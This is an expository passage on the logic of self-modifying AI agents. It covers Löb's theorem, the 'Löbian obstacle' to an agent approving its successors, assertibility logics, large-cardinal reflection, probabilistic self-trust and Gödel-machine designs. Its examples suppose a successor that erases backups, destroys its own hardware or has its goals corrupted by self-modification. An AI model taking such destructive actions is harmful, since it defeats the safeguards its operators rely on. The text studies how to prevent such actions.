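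Alonzo Church published his logic in 1932 as a new foundation for mathematics. He soon found a contradiction in it and revised the axioms. In a letter to Gödel that year, he argued that the only evidence for the consistency of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* was that people had used it for years without finding a contradiction. He argued that use could provide the same kind of evidence for his own system. Two of his students, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, later showed that the revised system was also inconsistent.

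Willard Van Orman Quine wrote *Mathematical Logic* almost forty years after Russell's discovery, when logicians knew the paradoxes well. Rosser still derived one of them, a paradox about the collection of all ordinals, from the book's axioms. Hao Wang repaired the system in 1950.

William Reinhardt suggested an axiom about infinite sets that is much stronger than those of ZFC. The axiom is that one can map the universe of sets into itself, moving at least one set, so that every statement true of some sets is also true of the sets they are mapped to. Kenneth Kunen proved that the axiom contradicts ZFC.

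These cases show that expert judgement does not guarantee consistency, and that two years of use without a contradiction is weak evidence of it. We can't infer from them how often carefully chosen axioms fail, because they were listed only because they failed. The delays before the contradictions were found may also be misleadingly short, because able logicians were studying these systems closely, whereas the shortest proof of a contradiction from a program's random axiom can be arbitrarily long. All four errors were also inconsistencies. If Frege's law had been consistent but had implied a false statement of arithmetic, Russell could not have exposed it by deriving a contradiction.

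### Which axiom to withdraw

A contradiction shows that at least one of the axioms used to derive it must be withdrawn, but not which one. Kunen's proof uses the axiom of choice, so one could keep Reinhardt's axiom and give up choice instead. Set theorists usually keep choice, which much of mathematics depends on. But for decades after Kunen's proof, nobody found a contradiction between Reinhardt's axiom and ZF alone, and some set theorists studied the two together.

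When sentences on its list cannot all be true together, the keep-until-refuted procedure rejects the one that comes last, whatever the sentences mean. Suppose A and B are independent of each other over PA, as in the earlier example, and C is the sentence "A and B are not both true". If the order is A, B, C, the program keeps A and B and rejects C. If the order is C, A, B, it keeps C and A and rejects B.

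Researchers on belief revision, who study how an agent should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with them, have proposed a less arbitrary rule. In the best-known theory, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, the agent changes as little as possible and gives up the beliefs that are least *entrenched*. Amidei and colleagues write that a belief is entrenched if it explains a lot, which is different from being probable. A general law may be less certain than an isolated fact, but the agent would lose more by giving it up. By this standard, set theorists had good reason to keep the axiom of choice. But an entrenched belief can still be false, and a false axiom that a program uses in many proofs may become the hardest to remove.

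Lucas considered two rules for handling a contradiction. One rejects the last axiom on a list, and the other rejects whichever of the two contradictory conclusions has the longer proof. He complained that a machine with such rules would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another, just to avoid a contradiction. This is a good objection to the rule about longer proofs, which leaves the bad axiom in place. An agent following that rule could still install a dangerous patch if the proof that the patch is safe was the shorter one. But the objection does not apply to a program that withdraws the axiom along with everything that depends on it, which Lucas said people do with dubious axioms.

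Withdrawing an axiom can also mean losing a useful consequence of it. After Russell's letter, Frege tried to repair Basic Law V, but Stanisław Leśniewski later showed that the new version is inconsistent if there are at least two objects. Logicians found that Frege's derivation of arithmetic needs only one consequence of the original law, now called Hume's principle. It states that two collections have the same number of members exactly when their members can be paired one to one. George Boolos proved in 1987 that this principle is consistent if a standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers is.

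Amidei and colleagues study programs that replace a refuted axiom with a revised version instead of its negation. Some of these programs reach completions of PA that the original dialectical systems cannot. But revision may go on forever. For example, a program might try the axiom "no prime is greater than 10" and multiply the limit by 10 each time it finds a contradiction. Every version fails because there are infinitely many primes. In these systems, each revision also makes the program start again on all the later axioms, so it never settles on any of them.

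## Whether an agent can trust a successor with new axioms

An agent's *successor* is either the version of itself that acts after it adds, withdraws or revises an axiom, or a new agent that it builds. A careful agent would want to prove in advance that a successor will do no harm. In general it cannot, even if the successor keeps the same axioms, because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955.

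### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. The logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own *provability*. Does the theory prove it? Löb showed that it does, by proving something more general:

*Let T be a theory that contains PA. If T proves Prov(A) → A, then T proves A.*

The proof uses the same three facts about Prov as that of the second incompleteness theorem: T can prove that each of its theorems is provable, that consequences of provable sentences are provable, and that if A is provable, so is Prov(A). Suppose T proves Prov(A) → A.

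1. By the lemma about self-reference, there is a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (Prov(L) → A). A rough reading of L is "if I am provable, then A".
2. T proves L → (Prov(L) → A). By the first two facts, it also proves Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)).
3. By the third fact, T proves Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)). It therefore proves Prov(L) → Prov(A).
4. Since T proves Prov(A) → A, it proves Prov(L) → A.
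5. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1, so T proves L.
6. T therefore proves Prov(L), and by step 4 it proves A.

If A is 0 = 1, then Prov(A) → A is equivalent to Con(T), and Löb's theorem becomes the second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent cannot approve a copy of itself

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward design fails because of Löb's theorem, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

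Suppose an agent reasons in T and acts only if T proves the action safe. The agent considers switching to a faster successor with the same rule and axioms.

1. The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor acts only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. It does not know which actions the successor will consider. (If it could work all of that out in advance, it would have little use for a successor.) It needs an argument that covers every action.
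3. The natural argument is: "If the successor takes action a, then T proves that a is safe, so a is safe."
4. The last step requires Prov(a is safe) → a is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe.

For example, let a be the action of erasing the backups immediately, and suppose T proves that a is not safe. If T also proved that every action it proves safe is in fact safe, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that a is safe, and it would be inconsistent.

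A successor with additional axioms is no easier to approve. Let T′ be T with some new axioms. Every proof in T is also a proof in T′, so if T proved that every action T′ proves safe is in fact safe, it would prove the same about the actions T proves safe. The agent therefore cannot approve a successor that adds Con(T), even though that addition is harmless if T is sound. Adding a definition causes the same problem. T can prove that the definition leads to no new theorems in the old language, but this shows only that the successor's actions have safety proofs in T, and the argument stops at step 4 again.

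The agent could limit the successor to proofs of at most n symbols. T does prove "if A has a proof of at most n symbols, then A", because it can check every such proof. But then the agent has to do in advance the work it wanted the successor to do.

### An assistant whose proofs need rechecking

The obstacle affects even simple cooperation. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine M that reasons in T and may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A. To save time, M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in T, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A.

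M now knows Prov(A), but it cannot infer A. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant, because M might find a short argument that A has a proof when the proof itself is too long for any computer to write out.

The obvious remedy is to let M act on Prov(A) whenever it may act on A. This solves both problems if T is sound. Weaver describes two further cases that the remedy does not cover.

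In the first case, M may act once it has proved "for every n, A(n)". M can prove that every A(n) has a proof, but it cannot prove the general statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether one could design a theory that can always go from the first of these results to the second. Weaver shows that no consistent theory T containing PA can. The counterexample takes A(n) to be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

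1. If n does not code such a proof, a finite calculation shows this, so T proves A(n).
2. If n does code such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "for every n, Prov(A(n))".
4. If T could go on to infer "for every n, A(n)", it would prove Con(T).

In the second case, M proves "A or Prov(A)". M should act whichever half is true, but it may be unable to prove either one.

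Ignoring Prov when reading a theorem does not work. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". If we delete "PA proves" from both halves of this theorem, it becomes "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to the claim that PA is inconsistent.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

An agent could avoid the difficulties with proofs by testing each successor instead, but Yudkowsky objected that small risks add up over many changes. If each self-modification independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that the goals are intact is about 37% after 1,000 changes and below 1% after 5,000.

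Proofs do not have this problem. If the axioms are true, every change the agent proves safe is safe, however many changes it makes. If an axiom is false, any number of changes may be unsafe, but the risk comes from the axiom, and each change does not add a separate risk. Yudkowsky made this argument only for changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents the agent's goals. He also thought such proofs were realistic because computer chips behave very predictably.

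New axioms weaken this argument. If each successor adopts an axiom that nobody has shown to be true, each one adds a new chance of error, and the risks accumulate again. The agent needs a way to approve successors that does not depend on a series of guesses.

### Successors with weaker theories

An agent can approve a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. For example, a sequence of theories might start with PA and add, at each stage, the statement that the previous theory is consistent. An agent that uses stage 10 can prove that stage 9 is consistent, and therefore that every Π1 theorem of stage 9 is true. If "safe" means never erasing the backups, this is enough for the agent to approve a successor that uses stage 9. That successor can approve one that uses stage 8, and so on.

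After ten changes, the agent's theory is PA, and it can approve only successors with theories weaker than PA. Starting at an infinite stage, such as ω, lets the agent choose how many changes to allow for, but the next step down from ω is to a finite stage, and the agent eventually runs out of changes because every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

*Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) proves that there are endless descending chains of true theories in which each theory states that the later ones are true. But the proof does not produce an example, so an agent cannot use it to find its next successor. The result also fails if the theories contain some basic facts about a predicate for computable ordinals.

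A post on the forum LessWrong, *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, suggests that the agent could believe that its logic L is sound but keep that belief outside L. It would then accept the conclusion of any proof in L, whoever found it. A reply objects that L and the belief together form a stronger system, L′, so the agent can trust agents that use L but not a copy of itself, which uses L′. The objection is correct if the agent uses the belief in a fixed way to decide what to do, because the belief then works like an axiom.

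### Keeping the rule for replacements fixed

Another option is to let successors change everything except the part that approves changes. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that can replace itself with an update but must never overwrite a certain file. It could require every update to leave the replacement mechanism unchanged and to come with a proof that the new version protects the file until the next replacement. The designers then need to verify only once that the proof checker works and that the statements whose proofs it accepts are true.

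A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI reflection problem* proposed a similar design, in which a fixed program M searches for proofs and replaces a second program, O, whenever it finds a better program. M cannot rewrite itself, but it can give O the ability to do so. The commenter noted that M treats programs as if they were outside the world, so O might accidentally destroy the hardware M runs on. To prevent this, M would have to reason about itself.

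The theorem prover Milawa can replace its whole proof checker but, as Fallenstein and Kumar describe, it requires a proof that the new checker accepts only sentences that the old one could already prove. The new checker is then as reliable as the old one, and nobody has to prove that either is sound. Milawa can keep replacing its checker this way without running out of logical strength. However, its rule excludes any axiom that proves something new in the same language, including Con(T).

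### Paying for trust with large infinities

Fallenstein and Kumar also describe a system that can change its replacement mechanism. They work in HOL4, a version of the HOL theorem prover, and assume that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an infinite size, larger than that of the natural numbers, that is too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining fewer than that many smaller sets.

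With this assumption, HOL can prove that its ordinary theorems are true:

1. The cardinal is large enough to build a model of HOL inside HOL. The construction ensures that a sentence has the same meaning inside the model as outside.
2. HOL proves that every theorem of ordinary HOL is true in every model.
3. So if ordinary HOL proves a sentence, the sentence is true in this model, and therefore true outside it.

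A system that assumes one inaccessible cardinal can trust only proofs that do not use that assumption. It has to assume two to trust proofs that assume one, and in general n + 1 to trust proofs that assume n. A technique called *model polymorphism* lets every version of the system use the same rule, which avoids the chain of weaker and weaker theories.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and all later versions that it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof of this sentence:

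*For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).*

Suppose we have checked that the first version behaves safely until it replaces itself. To show that it is safe for ten updates, we assume ten nested inaccessible cardinals. Any version v that the first version installs comes with a proof of the sentence above. The largest cardinal gives us a model that contains the other nine, so the proved sentence is true there for t = 9, and v is safe for nine updates. Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover, so the next version can require exactly the same kind of proof.

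To cover any number of updates, we have to assume that nests of every finite length exist. They do if there is a *Mahlo cardinal*, a still larger size with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as the size itself. Set theorists often study this assumption, but if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists. So an agent that wants to protect one file has to rely on a claim about very large infinite sets. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection method in about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof scripts, but left its use in an actual self-modifying system for later work.

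### Assertible sentences

Weaver proposes a solution that needs no large cardinals. He adds a symbol □ to arithmetic, where □A means that A is *assertible*: there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The axioms for □ include these:

- A → □A
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- (for every n, □A(n)) ↔ □(for every n, A(n))

Weaver does not include the axiom □A → A, because adopting it would mean accepting all justifications at once, including those that use the axiom itself. He also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "B or ¬B" for every sentence B. He keeps that assumption for ordinary arithmetic but not for sentences that contain □.

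These restrictions prevent a paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬□L. If L holds, then □L follows from the first axiom and ¬□L follows from the equivalence. This is a contradiction, so we have proved ¬L. Under the restrictions, the argument stops there. But if we also had □L → L, then ¬L would imply ¬□L, which is equivalent to L, and we would have proved both L and ¬L.

For a theory T in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, Weaver constructs a larger theory, T□. It has T's axioms, the axioms for □, induction for the new sentences, and a "jump" axiom stating that all of these axioms are assertible. His Theorem 3.1 states that T□ proves two things about itself:

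- For every sentence A, if T□ proves A, then □A.
- □Con(T□).

In the proof of the first result, the jump axiom makes the other axioms assertible, and A → □A makes the jump axiom assertible. Each proof step preserves assertibility, so by induction every theorem is assertible. In the proof of the second, T□ proves that for every n it can prove "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", as in Weaver's earlier argument. Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and the third axiom makes the general statement, Con(T□), assertible too.

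Weaver's puzzles all disappear if the machine M reasons in T□ and may act on □A whenever it may act on A. When the assistant reports a proof of A, M infers □A and acts. If M proves that every A(n) has a proof, it infers that every A(n) is assertible, and then □(for every n, A(n)). If M proves "A or Prov(A)", it can infer □A because each half implies it.

M can approve some successors with new axioms. Suppose a successor adds Con(T□) as an axiom. If the successor proves A, then T□ proves Con(T□) → A, so the implication is assertible. Since Con(T□) is also assertible, A is assertible. M can prove this in advance. By the same reasoning, the consistency of the successor's theory is assertible, so M can approve a further successor that adds this consistency statement as an axiom.

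The method works only if T is sound. If T were PA + ¬Con(PA), for example, T□ would prove □A for every A, and M would approve every action. By Theorem 3.2, if T is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, T□ proves none of A, □A, □□A, and so on. T□ cannot prove this about itself, because it would then prove its own consistency. M also has to accept a proof of □A in place of a proof of A, since it often cannot prove A.

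The responses that keep formal proofs differ in what they assume and in which new axioms they allow:

| Response | What the agent relies on | New axioms it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker successors | A sound first theory that is stronger than the agent needs | None that bring the successor up to the agent's own strength |
| Milawa's rule | A sound first theory | Only those that provably add no theorems in the old language |
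| Model polymorphism | Nested inaccessible cardinals of every finite number | Those with which it can prove the successor safe, given the cardinals |
| Assertibility | A sound theory T | Those that it can prove assertible, including Con(T□) |

None of them lets an agent approve an axiom that it picked at random from the undecided sentences.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and economists often describe an agent's knowledge with a logic instead of a list of proofs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that Löb's proof also works in these logics. If the agent can consider self-referential sentences, the proof needs only three rules: the agent knows whatever the logic proves, it knows the consequences of what it knows, and if it knows something, it knows that it knows it. The most popular logics of knowledge have all three rules and also assume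 that whatever an agent knows is true, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows everything, including 0 = 1.

Standard logics of belief assume only that the agent never believes a contradiction, not that its beliefs are true. This weaker assumption still causes the same failure. The agent believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", because the first half is false by assumption. By Löb's theorem, it therefore believes the contradiction.

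Ahrenbach suggests two logics that drop the third rule, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. This blocks Löb's proof, but a simpler paradox remains, which uses a sentence D equivalent to "the agent does not know D".

1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent does not know D. Therefore the agent does not know D.
2. That is what D states, so the logic has proved D.
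3. The agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it knows D. This contradicts step 1.

The argument never uses the rule that Ahrenbach dropped, so an agent that can consider D still reaches a contradiction, even though his logics are "Löb-safe" by his definition. To avoid the contradiction, the agent would also have to give up either the general principle that its knowledge is true or the rule that it knows everything the logic proves.

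### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent might be highly confident in its successor without proving anything. In 2013 Paul Christiano, working with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, looked for a way for an agent to have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents their principle. P(A) denotes the probability that the agent gives to A.

*If a < P(A) < b, then the agent is certain that a < P(A) < b.*

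Consider the sentence W, "the agent gives W a probability below 30%". If this probability, P(W), were below 30%, the agent would be certain of that, so P(W) would be 100%. If P(W) were above 30%, the agent would be certain that W is false, so P(W) would be 0%. Both cases are contradictions, so P(W) must be exactly 30%. The agent cannot know the exact figure, but it is certain that P(W) is between 29.99% and 30.01%, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that P(W) is slightly below 30%.

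Tarski showed that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, but this result shows that an agent can describe its own probabilities to any precision short of exact values. However, the proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist without giving a way to compute them. The announcement said that the result did not yet solve the problem of approving successors.

A comment below the announcement shows that such an agent can make bad decisions. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 10%", so P(G) is exactly 10%. The agent can take option A, which pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or option B, which pays $5. Option A is worth $9 on average. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. Because the agent gives zero probability to choosing A, the principle does not restrict what it believes about G in that case. It may believe that G would then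 probably be true, which makes A look worse than B, so it chooses B.

*Logical induction*, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, computes probabilities for mathematical sentences. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. It keeps adjusting the prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm uses PA, the price of each theorem approaches $1, and the price of an undecided sentence such as Con(PA) settles strictly between $0 and $1.

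An agent that uses logical induction does not have to choose between Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA) as a new axiom, so it never commits to the false one. It also learns to expect that its future probabilities will be more accurate than its present ones, which is a form of trust in its successors. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent may be badly wrong at any particular time. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Turning this trust into a general method for approving successors is difficult, as the title of "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", a post listed on LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, suggests.

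In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts its successor if it would not modify the successor given the chance. They study agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, meaning they choose the actions they would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about their situation.

Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good plan without it, in which the agent behaves as the modified version would have. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later decision.

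The second theorem is about an agent that chooses each action separately and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent never fails to coordinate in this way. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to assuming that the agent already considers its own decisions good, and they look for weaker assumptions. In both theorems the agent judges every successor by the same initial probabilities, so the results do not show when it should trust a successor that has changed them.

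### What an agent can know about its own code

A self-modifying agent can usually read its own code. Alexander discusses the result that a machine whose knowledge is all true cannot know both that its knowledge is true and exactly which program it is. If it knew its own program, it could express "I know A" as the arithmetical statement that this program eventually outputs A. Knowing that its knowledge is true would then imply Prov(A) → A for every A, and Löb's theorem would apply.

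Timothy Carlson proved William Reinhardt's conjecture that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, without knowing which one. This resembles Benacerraf's suggestion that people may be machines but cannot find out which ones. Alexander showed that a truthful machine can instead know its exact code if it doesn't have to know that it is truthful. Alexander's option seems more practical for an agent that edits its own code.

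Alexander extends both results to families of machines arranged in ranks. In one family, every machine knows the code of every machine, including itself, and knows that lower-ranking machines are truthful. In another, each machine also knows that it is truthful itself, but it knows the exact code only of lower-ranking machines. In both families, an agent can read the code of a lower-ranking successor and know that the successor is truthful.

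Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, give another argument for why a stronger system can trust a weaker one but not the reverse. Suppose a system S judges whether programs always halt, and is never wrong but may answer "don't know". Consider a program Q* that takes as input a program P and a record of S's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with S judging that P always halts, Q* runs P on the same input Q* received and returns a different answer. Otherwise Q* stops immediately.

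1. Q* always halts, because it runs P only if S has approved P, and S is never wrong.
2. S can never approve Q*. If it did, we could give Q* its own code and the record of that approval. Q* would then have to return an answer different from its own answer.

Anyone who trusts S can therefore prove that Q* always halts, although S cannot give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an AI system that is accurate and trusted cannot match human reasoning. Under their strict definitions, an accurate system never makes a false claim, and a system that matches human reasoning solves every problem for which people can prove the answer. Another program that trusts S could prove the same thing about Q*, so the argument does not depend on anything special about people. Trust in S is an extra axiom that lets a reasoner solve a problem S cannot.

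### Rewriting after a proof, or after a test

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is the best-known design for a program that proves a change to itself is an improvement before making it. It works on a task with an initial method while it searches for proofs about its own code. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after proving that making the rewrite now is better than continuing without it. Continuing includes any improvements it might find later, so Schmidhuber could prove that any rewrite it makes is optimal, given its axioms.

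That theorem does not show that the machine will ever rewrite itself. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* noted that it will do so if the proof is easy, for example if a lever gives it the maximum reward. In more complicated cases, the proof search might go on forever. To adopt a better proof search, the machine would have to show that the improvements it finds later will be real, and the natural argument for this assumes that its axioms are sound. Another commenter pointed out that the machine could not even use a standard encryption method without a proof that nobody can break it.

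The *Darwin Gödel Machine* of 2025 drops the requirement of proof. It is a coding agent that rewrites the software around its language model, tests the new versions on sets of programming problems, and keeps an archive of them to build on. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical self-improving systems have generally replaced proofs with tests and statistical estimates. The Huxley Gödel Machine, for example, estimates how successful a version's descendants will be, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators along with its agents.

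Zhang and colleagues show that self-reference is no obstacle to self-modifying programs. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem implies that a program can obtain its own source code, simulate it and plan changes to it. But no program can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement. For any program p, there could be a successor that works twice as fast but erases the backups if p ever halts. Switching to that successor is an improvement exactly when p never halts, so a general test for improvements would solve the halting problem.

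A test can give good evidence without deciding every case. Suppose a new version passes 1,000 independent safety tests. With the usual 95% confidence, its failure rate is below about 0.3%. That may be good enough for one change. But if every change really had a 0.3% chance of failure, the agent would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 changes without a failure. Yudkowsky's concern is that risks accumulate in this way. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations the agent will face later.

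Some false axioms are hard to catch by testing. For example, if an agent accepts ¬Con(PA) and waits for a search for a contradiction in PA to halt before it backs up its files, no finite test can expose its mistake. But tests can measure things that proofs cannot cover because nobody has written axioms for them, such as whether people find a program useful.

### Whether the obstacle matters for real agents

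Real agents rarely decide what to do by formal proof, so the Löbian obstacle may seem irrelevant to them. One commenter on the Yudkowsky and Herreshoff paper argued that work on any single model of a self-improving system has only a tiny chance of applying to a future AI system, because there are so many possible models. These include a chess program that adjusts its own weights and a growing national economy.

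When Yudkowsky announced the paper, he had already acknowledged that its agents are very different from realistic ones, and that it did not solve the problem for agents that use probabilities or have limited computing power. He had defended the simple model with an analogy to chess. A program that plays perfectly by examining every possible game is useless in practice because it would take far too long, but someone who could not describe that program would not understand chess well enough to write a practical one. Similarly, someone who cannot say how an agent with unlimited computing power should trust its successor is probably not ready to build a limited agent that does. He replied to the commenter that a precise model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can say exactly what it leaves out.

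The analogy supports studying simple models but does not show that this model is the right one. Practical chess programs approximate the perfect player, but systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine do not approximate a prover. Their main difficulty is whether their tests are good enough, and Löb's theorem has little bearing on that. Agents that use probabilities also avoid the theorem in its original form and face different problems, as Christiano's and Demski's work shows.

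The obstacle applies as stated to systems that do rely on proofs, such as Milawa or Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system. Their designers have to choose which part will stay fixed or which stronger assumption will justify changing it.
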